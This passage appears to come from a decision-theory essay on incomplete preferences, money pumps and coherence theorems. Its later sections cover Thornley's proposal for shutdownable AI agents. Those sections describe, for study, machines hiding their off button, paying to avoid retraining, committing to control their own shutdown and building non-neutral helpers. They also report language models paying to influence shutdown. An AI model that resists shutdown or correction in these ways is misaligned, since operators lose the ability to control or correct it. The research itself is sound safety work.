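Petersen's own rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, also considers plans that were available earlier. The agent first applies Strong Maximality to the plans still open to it. From those that survive, it excludes any that was worse than another plan available at an earlier point, and it picks freely from the rest. In the souring pump, men who have taken the anchovy can keep it or swap it for mushroom without going against their current preferences. But ending up with mushroom was worse than keeping the pepperoni when they still had it, so they keep the anchovy. Since the agent always chooses from plans that pass Strong Maximality, the rule never makes it act against a preference.

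Whether an agent is invulnerable also depends on how it looks ahead. A naive agent makes a new plan at each step without considering whether it will carry the plan out. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and works backward from them. If it predicts a tie, it considers each way of resolving the tie as if that resolution were certain, then compares the results. The table shows what Petersen proves for agents with Suzumura consistent preferences.

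| How the agent chooses | If it knows what will happen | If chance plays a part |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic, with Strong Maximality | unexploitable | no result given |
| Naive, with Dynamic Strong Maximality | invulnerable | invulnerable if chances don't depend on its plans |
| Sophisticated, with Strong Maximality | may miss gains or accept losses | may miss gains or accept losses |
| Sophisticated, with Dynamic Strong Maximality | invulnerable | invulnerable |

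The condition on naive agents matters when a trader can predict what people will do. If he offers anchovy for mushroom only to people he expects to refuse pepperoni afterwards, the chance of getting an offer depends on what a person plans to do later. A sophisticated agent that uses Petersen's rule can handle such cases. A resolute agent is invulnerable by definition, because it picks an acceptable plan at the start and sticks to it.

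The proofs cover any finite number of offers and chance events, so they don't depend on the small decision trees that Wentworth distrusted. They assume that the agent's preferences stay the same as it moves through the tree and that it uses one definite set of probabilities. They don't answer Wentworth's other complaint, because Petersen shows only that an agent can keep its gaps without incurring losses. That gives the agent no reason to fill the gaps, but also no reason to prefer having them.

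An agent may also get offers it hadn't foreseen. Suppose the men hold mushroom, refuse anchovy, and only then discover that anchovy would have led to pepperoni. They have done worse than they could have. But an agent with complete preferences that was indifferent between mushroom and anchovy, and preferred pepperoni to both, might have refused the anchovy too. Petersen therefore attributes such losses to what the agent didn't know. He extends his rule to these cases: the agent reconsiders whenever it discovers new options, and rejects anything worse than an option it knew it could have had.

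## Judging from behaviour

Petersen's proofs assume that we already know the agent's preferences. Often we know only an agent's behaviour, or the values it has learned to attach to things, and have to work out whether a single utility function over final outcomes could explain them. This is especially hard when an agent has gaps in its preferences but avoids every dominated plan, because it never suffers the losses that might reveal the gaps.

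### Checking a table of values

An agent that plans ahead can keep a table of how much each state is worth at each time. A state describes the agent's situation, such as which pizza it holds. Some computer programs learn these values by trial and error, and Wentworth suggests in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* that people do something similar. People also pick up values from each other. Someone who hears that broccoli is healthy may start to value it without checking what it leads to. Values learned in these ways can be wrong, and we can sometimes find the errors without knowing what the agent wants.

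Wentworth starts with a simpler table, a stored copy of the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. If the copy has 3, 5 and 11 in a row, it must contain an error, because 3 + 5 is 8. We can tell this from those three entries alone.

The matching condition for an agent is the Bellman equation. It requires the value of a state now to equal the highest value of any state the agent can reach next:

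V(s, t) = the highest V(s′, t + 1) among the states s′ that the agent can reach from s in one step.

Backward induction uses this equation to fill in a table from the end, but we can also use it to check an existing table. In the number game described earlier, a player who holds 23 can keep it or change it to 25, 22 or 70. So the value of 23 with five turns left must equal the highest of those four numbers' values with four turns left. The whole game has 1,000 such conditions, one for each of the 100 numbers at each of the ten turns (own working).

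A utility function over final states fits a table only if the table meets every condition. In that case, the table's last column is such a function, and an agent that always moves to the state with the highest value will reach the best final state it can.

The agent's goal affects only the last column, while the conditions depend on which moves are possible. Suppose John dines alone and knows that someone will make him one last offer, to swap mushroom for sausage. Just before that offer, mushroom must be worth as much to him as eating mushroom or eating sausage, whichever is higher, which is 4. The same equation gives 2 for a diner who values mushroom at 2 and sausage at 0. We can therefore find mistakes in a diner's table without knowing the diner's tastes. If the table puts anchovy at 5 before the offer and at 1 as a dinner, it is wrong, because nobody will offer anything for anchovy (own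 working).

The diner may have expected an anchovy collector, in which case the table would be right for the trades the diner had in mind. A failed check can therefore mean that the agent has the wrong values or wrong beliefs about its environment.

David's and John's separate columns can also fail. In the earlier case where David vetoes a certain offer of pepperoni for anchovy, John's column gives anchovy a value of 1, but the Bellman equation requires 3, because the pair's choices don't maximize John's utility (own working).

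### Two ways to treat ties

Many agents have no table we can inspect, so we start from a policy, which gives the agent's choice in every state at every time. We can then ask whether any table that satisfies the Bellman equation fits the policy. The answer depends on what an agent may do when two options have the same value, and Wentworth considers two possibilities. Under the strict reading, the agent always takes the highest-valued option and chooses at random between tied options. Under the loose reading, it never takes a lower-valued option over a higher-valued one, but it may break ties in any way.

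Suppose an agent always swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. Under the strict reading, the carrot must be worth more than the cookie, the pizza more than the carrot, and the cookie more than the pizza. No table can satisfy all three conditions. Under the loose reading, each item need only be worth at least as much as the one the agent gave up for it, so all three items must have the same value.

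On the loose reading, a table that gives everything the same value fits any policy. A test that uses this reading must therefore check whether a table with differing values also fits.

### The toy coherence theorem

Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) considers an agent that always knows its current state, whose action fully determines the next state, and that cares only about the state it is in at the end. He proves that some policies are optimal only for a utility function that gives every final state the same utility. These are the policies whose inconsistent choices link all the final states together.

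The simplest example is an agent that could move from any state to any other at every step but always stays where it is. Staying in a given state is optimal only if no other final state is better. This is true of every state, so they must all have the same utility.

The general proof has five steps.

1. For any utility function over final states, backward induction gives the value of every earlier state. A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a next state with the highest value.
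2. Suppose the agent could move to either A or B from two different states, and it moves to A from one and to B from the other. If the policy is optimal, A must be worth at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, so they have equal values.
3. The value of A is the utility of the final state that the policy reaches from A, and likewise for B. Those two final states must therefore have equal utilities.
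4. These equalities form chains. If x must equal y and y must equal z, then x must equal z. If the chains connect all the final states, only a uniform utility function is left.
5. If they don't, we can sort the final states into groups that must have equal utilities, line the groups up so that the policy never chooses a lower group over a higher one, and number them. The policy is optimal for the resulting function, which isn't uniform.

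The last step works only if the policy's choices don't rank the groups in a circle. In the cookie example, the agent never reverses a choice between two items, yet all three items must have the same value. Wentworth treats a circle as another inconsistency, so the chains in the fourth step must include circles as well as direct reversals (own working).

The theorem applies to any series of choices that affects where the agent ends up, and it doesn't involve traders. It therefore avoids an objection that critics often make to money-pump arguments, which is that nobody in real life will try to swindle an agent this way.

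### Why only final states count

Another common objection is that we can describe any behaviour as utility maximization by assigning high utility to whatever the agent does. Wentworth agrees that this is possible if the utility function can cover anything, including each step along the way, because we could then suppose that the agent gets a large reward for each action at the moment it acts. The theorem rules out some behaviour only because it sets all such rewards to zero.

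A comment on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* shows how adding short-term rewards can make any table of values correct. The reward for each action is the value of the current state minus the highest value the agent can still get afterwards. (The comment prints the two terms the other way round, which gives the wrong sign.) Suppose John's table values mushroom at 1 just before a guaranteed offer of sausage, although it should be 4. If the reward is −3 for swapping and −1 for refusing, he gets 4 − 3 = 1 by swapping and 2 − 1 = 1 by refusing, so the table is correct and both choices are optimal (own working).

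Wentworth concludes that coherence is an interesting requirement only for agents that plan for the distant future. Another commenter objected that an agent can plan for the future and care about the present too. For example, Bob may want to get out of debt eventually and to act honourably all the time. If the final states describe only his bank balance, his choices may fail the test even though he pursues clear aims sensibly.

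We could let Bob pass by adding a record of his lies to each final state. But if we add a complete record of everything he did, every policy passes, because we can define a final state's utility as minus the number of times he departed from that policy (own working). Gustafsson requires outcomes to include everything the agent cares about, but the more detail we put into outcomes, the less behaviour the test can rule out, so we have to decide what counts as an outcome before we look at the choices.

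### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that chance plays no part. Wentworth says that the theorem could easily be extended to let chance affect which state comes next, but that the proof fails when the agent is unsure which state it is in. Suppose John has mushroom and someone offers to trade him a closed box that is equally likely to contain pepperoni or cheese. The box is worth (3 + 0) / 2 = 1.5 to him, so he keeps the mushroom, which is worth 2. When the box contains pepperoni, an observer who can see inside will see John refuse to trade mushroom for pepperoni. If he accepts the same trade when the box is open, his choices look inconsistent, although he maximizes expected utility both times (own working).

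Small mistakes are less of a problem. If an agent's choices are always within some small amount of the best available, and it sometimes chooses A over B and sometimes B over A, then the values of A and B differ by at most that amount. The differences can be larger when the inconsistent choices form a longer chain.

We also need to know what the agent would do in every state, including those it never reaches. This is easy to find out if the agent is a program we can run from many starting points, but hard if it is a person we can only watch.

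### The pizza committee at its last offer

David and John's last offer fits the theorem's setting. Both can see the pizza they hold and the one on offer, and they will eat whichever they choose. For eight of the ten pairs of toppings, they end up with the same pizza whichever one they start with. For the other two pairs, they keep what they have. The table shows what these choices imply for the three toppings in those two pairs, under the loose reading (own working).

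| Pair | If they hold the first | If they hold the second | What the utilities must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom, anchovy | keep mushroom | keep anchovy | equal |
| Anchovy, pepperoni | keep anchovy | keep pepperoni | equal |
| Mushroom, pepperoni | swap for pepperoni | keep pepperoni | pepperoni at least as high as mushroom |

Mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni must all have the same utility. Cheese can have a lower utility because the men always give it up, and sausage can have a higher one because they never give it up. If cheese gets 0, the three middle toppings 1 and sausage 2, every choice the men make is optimal. They therefore pass the theorem's test, although their joint preferences have no utility representation. A utility representation would have to give pepperoni a higher number than mushroom. Under the theorem, they may break ties in any way, so they can always take pepperoni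 over mushroom even if the two have the same utility.

Under the strict reading, no single utility function can represent the men's preferences. They always keep mushroom when offered anchovy, so mushroom must have the higher utility, but they also always keep anchovy when offered mushroom, which would require the opposite.

The loose test also depends on the menu. If the restaurant runs out of cheese and sausage, only the three middle toppings are left, and they must all have the same utility. The men now fail, although their tastes and their veto rule haven't changed. Someone who is merely indifferent can fail the strict test, because a person choosing between two identical pepperoni pizzas may always keep the one in front of them to avoid the bother of swapping (own working). To tell a gap from indifference, we still need to improve one of the options slightly.

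### One evening or many

An agent that follows the Caprice Rule is harder than the veto committee to distinguish from a utility maximizer, because it never ends up with something worse than it could have had. In the comments on Wentworth and Lorell's essay, one reader argued that such an agent is indistinguishable from a utility maximizer. Thornley replied that the Caprice Rule, unlike complete preferences, allows an agent to trade A for B, trade B back for A, and then refuse to trade A for an improved B.

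In the pizza example, the men swap mushroom for anchovy and back again, then turn down anchovy plus a dollar. The swaps suggest that they don't prefer either topping to the other, and someone who was indifferent would have taken the dollar. But the reader pointed out that a utility maximizer that liked mushroom best could make the same choices. If it knew it could swap back, it would lose nothing by giving up the mushroom for a while, and an agent doesn't have to take the shortest route to what it wants.

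Both are right, because they have different tests in mind. The reader asked whether some utility function could have produced a single sequence of actions, given what the agent knew about its environment. If the agent foresees its offers, some utility function always could, because we can assign the highest utility to whatever the agent ended up with. Even men who swapped pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom would pass, because they might like mushroom best (own working). A single sequence therefore can't distinguish a utility maximizer from a Caprice agent or from a foolish one.

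The test is harder to pass if we already know some of the agent's preferences. Suppose we know David's and John's utilities, and they choose olive from a menu of olive, pepperoni and anchovy pizzas. The Caprice Rule allows this choice if they can't toss a coin between the other two, because David prefers olive to pepperoni and John prefers it to anchovy. But every weighted sum of their utilities ranks at least one of the other pizzas above olive, so this one choice shows that they aren't maximizing any such sum (own working).

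Thornley was considering an agent's behaviour across many separate choices. A Caprice agent may always choose an improved A over A, yet when offered B and either version of A, it may sometimes choose B and sometimes not. Suppose the men face a single, final choice each evening. One evening they choose anchovy over mushroom, and another evening mushroom over anchovy with a dollar. If one utility function explained both choices, anchovy would be worth at least as much as mushroom, and mushroom at least as much as anchovy with a dollar. But the men prefer anchovy with a dollar to plain anchovy, so no fixed utility function fits their behaviour.

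If the men toss a coin each time, an observer who offers each choice once has a one in four chance of seeing both revealing answers. The chance rises to 77% if each choice is offered on three evenings, and to 94% with five. Under the veto rule, two offers are enough, because the men will refuse mushroom when they hold anchovy, and will refuse anchovy plus a dollar when they hold mushroom (own working).

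The offers in Thornley's original sequence would also reveal a gap if each one came as a surprise. An agent that liked mushroom best wouldn't trade it for anchovy unless it knew it could get the mushroom back. Thornley told another reader that the observer must also know at least one of the agent's preferences in advance, such as its liking for the extra dollar. Otherwise the observer couldn't rule out that the agent refused the improved pizza because it dislikes money.

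According to a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an agent under Petersen's rule picks one of its acceptable plans when it is switched on, then acts as though its preferences were complete. An observer who watches only what it does afterwards will not be able to tell that its preferences are incomplete. The observer would have to start the agent several times and see whether it picks different plans.

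Choices made while more offers are coming are also harder to interpret, because they depend on beliefs as well as tastes. Suppose John, dining alone, gives up pepperoni for mushroom while vegetarians may still come. He may like mushroom better, or he may think there is more than an even chance of swapping it for sausage. He may also refuse a pizza because he is waiting for a better offer. The last offer is the best time to test his tastes, because he then has no later offers to consider (own working).

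### Testing people's choices

In the standard test of whether a utility function fits a person's choices, economists give the person a budget and a set of prices, record what the person buys, and repeat this with many different prices. Suppose the choices show, directly or through a chain of other choices, that the person likes bundle x at least as much as bundle y. Under the generalized axiom of revealed preference, the person must then never buy y when x would have cost less. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy this axiom exactly when some continuous utility function that increases with the amount of each good fits them. The function must increase, so one that gives everything the same utility doesn't count.

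In *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), Dembo, Kariv and colleagues applied the test to 154 people who divided their budgets among three assets, each of which paid out in a different state of the world. Only 20 passed exactly, but most of the others came close. More than two thirds of all participants scored above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect pass. A score of 0.9 means a person's inconsistent choices may have wasted up to a tenth of the budget.

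We can't tell from these results how many people have gaps in their preferences. Participants had to choose every time, so a violation could come from a simple mistake or from a gap that someone filled on a whim. Someone with gaps could also show no violations by filling them the same way each time.

Letting people choose more than one item helps reveal indifference. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, showed 138 people 50 menus of consumer goods and let them pick several items from each. Most came close to maximizing a utility function with at least one tie. But people who can't compare two goods may also pick both, so this design doesn't clearly distinguish indifference from an inability to compare.

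Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people say directly whether they were indifferent between two options or didn't know how they ranked them. The 639 participants in their main sample compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. For each of 50 pairs, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say they didn't know. They also made the same 50 comparisons without the last two answers, so they had to choose one gamble.

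Participants had a reason to answer carefully, because they might be paid according to their answers. A computer program used their rankings to predict which gamble they would prefer in a new comparison, and any payment depended on that prediction. The program ignored comparisons where they had said they didn't know.

About 39% of participants said at least once that they didn't know, and they did so in 3.3 of 50 comparisons on average. Overall, participants gave this answer in only about 3% of comparisons and reported indifference in about 4.5%.

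Several results suggest that people distinguished being indifferent from not knowing. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% said the options were the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They also tended to report indifference when gambles were similar and to say they didn't know when gambles were further apart. In another experiment with 200 people, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payments, as the table shows.

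| Comparison, with x and y hidden | Ranked one higher | Ranked them the same | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 or x, against $14 or x | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| $14 or x, against $8 or x | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| $14 or x, against $14 or y | 13% | 51% | 36% |

People said they didn't know mainly when the hidden payments mattered to the comparison, rather than whenever a payment was hidden. This is good evidence that they could report a lack of knowledge, but someone who doesn't know what x and y are might have a clear preference after finding out.

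The main experiment gives better evidence about tastes. If gaps came mostly from uncertainty about the next word of the day, they would become rarer when people knew the probabilities. Nielsen and Rigotti repeated the experiment with known chances of one third or one half, and 37% of participants still said at least once that they didn't know which option they preferred. Many of these gaps therefore resemble David and John's disagreement about toppings more than the one about how often vegetarians turn up.

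The experiment still relies on what people say. A more direct test would improve one gamble slightly and see whether people who had said they didn't know still couldn't rank the pair. Nielsen and Rigotti report a related check. When participants had said they didn't know about a gamble and then stated a preference about one that paid at least as much in either outcome, they favoured the better one 87% of the time. When they had first said they were indifferent, the figure was 89%. But these percentages leave out people who still didn't know after the improvement, whose answers would show that a gap in their preferences had remained (own working).

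Forcing people to choose made their choices less consistent. When they had to choose, 4% of the cases that Nielsen and Rigotti could check were circular, compared with 1.7% of the strict preferences people stated when they had all four answers. Forced choices also reversed 14% of people's stated strict preferences. If every reversal counts as a sign of a gap, 98% of participants had one. Nielsen and Rigotti find this plausible because reversals were most common in the same comparisons where other people said they didn't know. But hard comparisons could also cause more mistakes, and Nielsen and Rigotti accept that their data can't rule out tastes that vary at random. The 39% is therefore a safer estimate than the 98% for these simple gambles.

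Another way to detect a gap is to see whether someone will pay to put off a choice, an idea that *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) attributes to a 2006 paper by Danan and Ziegelmeyer. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, because either option will do. In an experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2021), which Nielsen and Rigotti describe, people chose between headsets and could pay a small amount to postpone the decision until the end of the session. About 35% did so at least once, and choices were more consistent when people could wait than when they had to decide immediately. Paying for a delay is stronger evidence than ticking a box, but it can't show whether someone has a lasting gap or just expects to make up their mind with more time.

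## Whether the gaps last

The gaps in an agent's preferences may close over time, even if it follows a rule, such as the Caprice Rule, that keeps it from losing anything by having them. The agent might let someone change its preferences, or its past choices might restrict its later ones until it behaves as if it had no gaps.

### Reversing a preference and filling a gap

Suppose someone offers David and John a pill that would make them prefer mushroom to pepperoni. They would then swap pepperoni for mushroom whenever they could, which is worse by their present preferences, so they refuse the pill. If the pill would instead make them prefer anchovy to pepperoni, they would eat anchovy on evenings when they could have had pepperoni. As a pair, they don't regard that as worse, so they have no joint reason to refuse this pill or to take it.

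Thornley concedes that an agent will resist the reversal of a strict preference but has no such reason to resist turning a gap into a preference. Filling a gap is also hard to undo. Once the men prefer anchovy, they have reason to refuse a pill that would restore the gap, because it would sometimes lead them to eat pepperoni instead. If an agent has a 10% chance of filling a gap at each opportunity, there is an 88% chance that it will have filled the gap after twenty opportunities (own calculation). The veto rule would prevent this, because John would block the pill that fills the gap. The risk is greater for an agent that chooses freely whenever it has no preference, as the Caprice Rule allows.

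The philosopher Tim L. Williamson has argued, on the other side, that the new preference would lead to choices that look bad by the old preferences. For example, suppose the men swap pepperoni for anchovy and then take a pill that makes them prefer mushroom to anchovy. They will swap the anchovy for mushroom, which they like less than the pepperoni they started with. Remembering the pepperoni no longer stops them, because refusing the mushroom would go against their new preference. If they had taken the pill before the first swap, they would have ranked pepperoni above both other toppings and kept it (own working). In this example, the men have a reason not to fill the gap partway through a series of trades, but no reason to keep it forever.

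### How past refusals add up

If an agent avoids losses by remembering what it turned down, each refusal can restrict its later choices. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls this trammelling. The worry is that, after enough choices, the agent will behave as if its preferences were complete.

Suppose a diner can't rank anchovy against pepperoni, however much money comes with either, but prefers more money to less when the topping is the same. She starts with a plain anchovy pizza and gets six surprise offers. She follows Petersen's rule for surprises, so she never takes anything worse than an option she knew she could have had (own working).

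| Offer | What she holds | Is she free to choose? | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni and $3 | anchovy | yes | refuses |
| Pepperoni and $1 | anchovy | no, because she turned down pepperoni and $3 | refuses |
| Pepperoni and $4 | anchovy | yes | accepts |
| Anchovy and $2 | pepperoni and $4 | yes | refuses |
| Anchovy and $1 | pepperoni and $4 | no, because she turned down anchovy and $2 | refuses |
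| Anchovy and $5 | pepperoni and $4 | yes | either |

Each time she refuses a topping, the minimum amount of money she will accept with it rises. If nobody had offered more than $3 with pepperoni, she would have kept refusing it, and an observer might have concluded that she preferred anchovy. But her preferences would still have a gap, because she could either accept or refuse a better offer of pepperoni.

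Petersen proves two results about surprises, both for cases without chance events. If the agent discovers only new routes to outcomes it already knew about, it can choose between those outcomes as freely as before. If it discovers new outcomes, trammelling can occur. If we can sort the outcomes into classes so that the agent can compare any two in the same class and none in different classes, though, it can still choose freely among at least one outcome from each class, however many choices it faces. The diner has two classes, one for each topping, so she always keeps some freedom to choose between them.

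David and John's menu doesn't meet this condition. They can compare anchovy with cheese and cheese with mushroom, but not anchovy with mushroom, so the five pizzas don't divide into separate classes (own working). Under Petersen's rule, then, gaps that divide the outcomes into classes are more likely to last than gaps scattered across a ranking.

For an agent that knows which offers may come and how likely each one is, Petersen and Eric Chen give a conceptual argument, not a proof. They argue that the agent chooses a plan that covers every contingency, and its later choices only carry out that plan. They compare it to a hungry, thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay when it set off.

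A commenter replied that this only moves the trammelling to the moment when the agent picks its plan. The mule's predictability is harmless, but a machine with no preference about whether someone presses its off button might pick a plan in which nobody does, and then stop its operators from interfering. Petersen answered that the plans an agent was free to pick show where its gaps are, and that a safe machine would need to meet further conditions. Both points are reasonable, but they don't resolve the commenter's concern, because an operator cares about how the machine behaves after it has picked a plan.

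### Waiting or settling early

Sometimes an agent has a reason to leave a gap open for now. David Kreps showed in 1979 that uncertainty about future tastes can make a longer menu more attractive. Suppose a diner will have either David's tastes or John's tomorrow, with equal chances, and we can measure both on the same scale. If she orders tonight, pepperoni is worth 2.5 to her on average and anchovy 2. If she waits and picks the topping she likes better, her dinner is worth 3 (own working).

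This works only if she expects to have a preference by tomorrow. Suppose she will still be torn between David's standard and John's, and will toss a coin. She could toss it tonight and have the same chance of each topping. If she dislikes deciding at the table, settling the matter tonight is better by both standards (own working). The economists Eric Danan, Ani Guerdjikova and Alexander Zimper have modelled people who dislike choosing between options they can't rank and so prefer to commit themselves to a shorter menu.

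Ordering ahead settles one dinner but leaves the gap in the diner's preferences, since the diner can toss the coin again the next day. So an agent that dislikes indecision has a reason to commit to particular choices, but that alone doesn't give it a reason to complete its preferences. The agent also has little reason to keep a gap permanently for the sake of flexibility, because waiting is valuable only when it expects to learn something.

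### Gaps about when to shut down

These questions matter in practice for Thornley's proposal to train artificial agents to have no preference about when they are shut down. An agent that pursues almost any goal may do better if it keeps running, which gives it a reason to resist being switched off. The training is meant as a failsafe in case the agent's other preferences turn out to be wrong.

His condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, up to the moment of shutdown. Under POST, the agent can prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but never has a preference between trajectories of different lengths. For example, it may prefer a long life with two coins to an equally long life with one, but it has no preference between either of these and a shorter life. Its preferences are therefore strongly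 incomplete. Trajectories of the same length form a class, and Petersen's limit on trammelling requires classes of this kind (own working).

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. POST alone might therefore produce an agent that resists shutdown half the time. Operators want a stronger condition called Neutrality, which says that the agent never accepts doing worse at some length, and no better at any other, to make one length more likely than another. The table gives an example (own working).

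| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Coins if early | Coins if late | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the off button alone | 80% | 5 | 12 | 6.4 |
| Pay a coin to hide the button | 20% | 4 | 11 | 9.6 |

A machine that maximizes its average number of coins will hide the button. A neutral machine compares hiding the button with leaving it alone, separately for early and late shutdown. Hiding it would leave the machine with one coin fewer in both cases, so it leaves the button alone.

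Thornley proves that POST implies Neutrality when combined with other conditions that he expects competent agents to meet. The main one is that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't pay to change the chances of getting each. An agent can have gaps without meeting this condition. Suppose a wheel gives David and John an even chance of anchovy or pepperoni, and a waiter will raise the chance of pepperoni to 90% for a dollar. If a dollar matters little to John, he will want to pay. David won't, so the pair has no preference between paying and not paying, and a rule that lets them choose freely in such cases would allow them to pay (own working). A shutdown proposal therefore needs a rule about paying as well as gaps.

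Neutrality also strengthens Williamson's argument. If someone retrained the machine in the table to prefer late shutdown, it would hide the button and end up a coin poorer at either length. That is worse by its present preferences, so it has a reason to stay neutral. It might pay a little to avoid the retraining, which its designers may not want. But the machine loses this reason if it doesn't expect to face a choice in which the new preference would cost it anything (own working).

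### Training for neutrality

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a training method and tried it on very simple agents. An agent moves around a small grid and collects coins, and it can press a button that delays shutdown. It plays the same grid many times in a row, and earns less for repeating a length it has already chosen often. On run number i, a coin of value c earns

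λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, n is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of this length.

Suppose λ is one half, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen a short run all four times so far. On the fifth run, the formula multiplies its reward by 1/4 if it chooses a short run again and by 4 if it chooses a long one (own working). The agent can't tell from its observations which lengths it chose before, so it can't alternate between them. It does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting as many coins as it can.

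In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied the method to neural networks and language models. They trained neural networks on the grids with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps, then tested them on new grids. On a scale of randomness where 1 means an even split between two lengths, the agents scored about 0.75 and 0.77. In a single grid, a score of 0.75 means choosing one length about 79% of the time (own calculation). The agents' shares of the coins available at their chosen length were also 11% and 18% larger than those of agents with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues hadn't expected this, and suggest that random choice kept the agents from learning the training grids too closely.

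A later version, *Towards shutdownable agents*, trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts that each offered a good and a bad short run and a good and a bad long run. The models then answered 500 new prompts of the same kind. Another 500 prompts tested Neutrality, which training hadn't covered directly. In these, making a longer run more likely raised a model's average score but lowered its score at every length.

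| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0% |

After training, both models almost always chose the better run of whichever length they picked. Their probability of paying fell well below one half, so they hadn't just become more random. In control prompts where influencing shutdown raised the score at every length, Qwen favoured influencing it, as a neutral agent should. Llama had become reluctant to do so even then, so it had learned something broader than Neutrality.

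Neutrality requires that a model never pay to influence shutdown, so how reassuring these numbers are depends on how the model picks its answers. If it always takes its most likely option, it will almost never pay. If it picks at random according to its probabilities, and its chance of paying is Qwen's average of 29.7%, it has a 97% chance of paying at least once in ten separate choices (own working).

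### What neutrality costs

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such agents give up too much. In his example, a run lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button that adds three more, which gives it time to collect a second coin. An ordinary agent learns to press the button. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, and would do the same even if the longer run offered a thousand coins. The usefulness measure in the experiments doesn't capture this loss, because it compares each run only with others of the same length.

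Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense too, and the team plans to test this. The answer may depend on what counts as shutdown. If a flat battery counts, a neutral robot won't give anything up to recharge just to keep working, so its designers would have to treat a flat battery differently (own working). Thorstad also doubts that there is enough evidence of dangerous resistance to shutdown to justify the drawbacks.

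### Long plans and new machines

The experiments show that training can produce random choice between lengths, and that this carries over to new grids and prompts. They provide little evidence about whether gaps last through long plans, because the language models answered single questions and the grids were small. No test let an agent change its own preferences, presented it with options it hadn't known about, or let it commit itself in advance.

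Commitment could matter even if the gap lasts. Suppose a machine will learn tomorrow whether it has a quick job or a slow one, with equal chances. The quick job earns 4 coins whenever shutdown comes. The slow job earns 10 coins if shutdown comes late and nothing if it comes early. If the machine leaves its off button alone, early and late shutdown are equally likely. It can pay one coin to make either time almost certain. The table compares two plans the machine could adopt today, with figures rounded to the nearest coin (own working).

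| Plan | Average coins if shutdown is early | Average coins if shutdown is late |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 2 | 7 |
| Pay for early shutdown with the quick job and late shutdown with the slow one | 3 | 9 |

Paying earns more at both lengths, so a neutral machine that could commit itself today would choose to control its own shutdown. If it waited until tomorrow, when it knows which job it has, it would leave the button alone, because paying would then only cost it a coin at either length. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a commenter raised a similar worry about a machine modelled as a committee, whose members might agree to cause shutdown when that paid well and prevent it when that paid better. Contracts put the same pressure on David and John's vetoes, and that pressure can arise even if the machine doesn't prefer one length to the other.

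A neutral machine might also build other machines that aren't neutral. In a reply to a reader of *Towards shutdownable agents*, Thornley accepted that POST doesn't prevent this, because the machine will create helpers if they improve its results at every length. He expects most helpers to be exact copies, since these are easy to make, and they would have the same gaps. To get a capable helper without the gaps, the machine would probably have to train one, and would then have to find a way to make it do what the machine wants. Thornley also argues that a neutral machine wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide such work in order to delay its own shutdown, so its operators would have a good chance of noticing.
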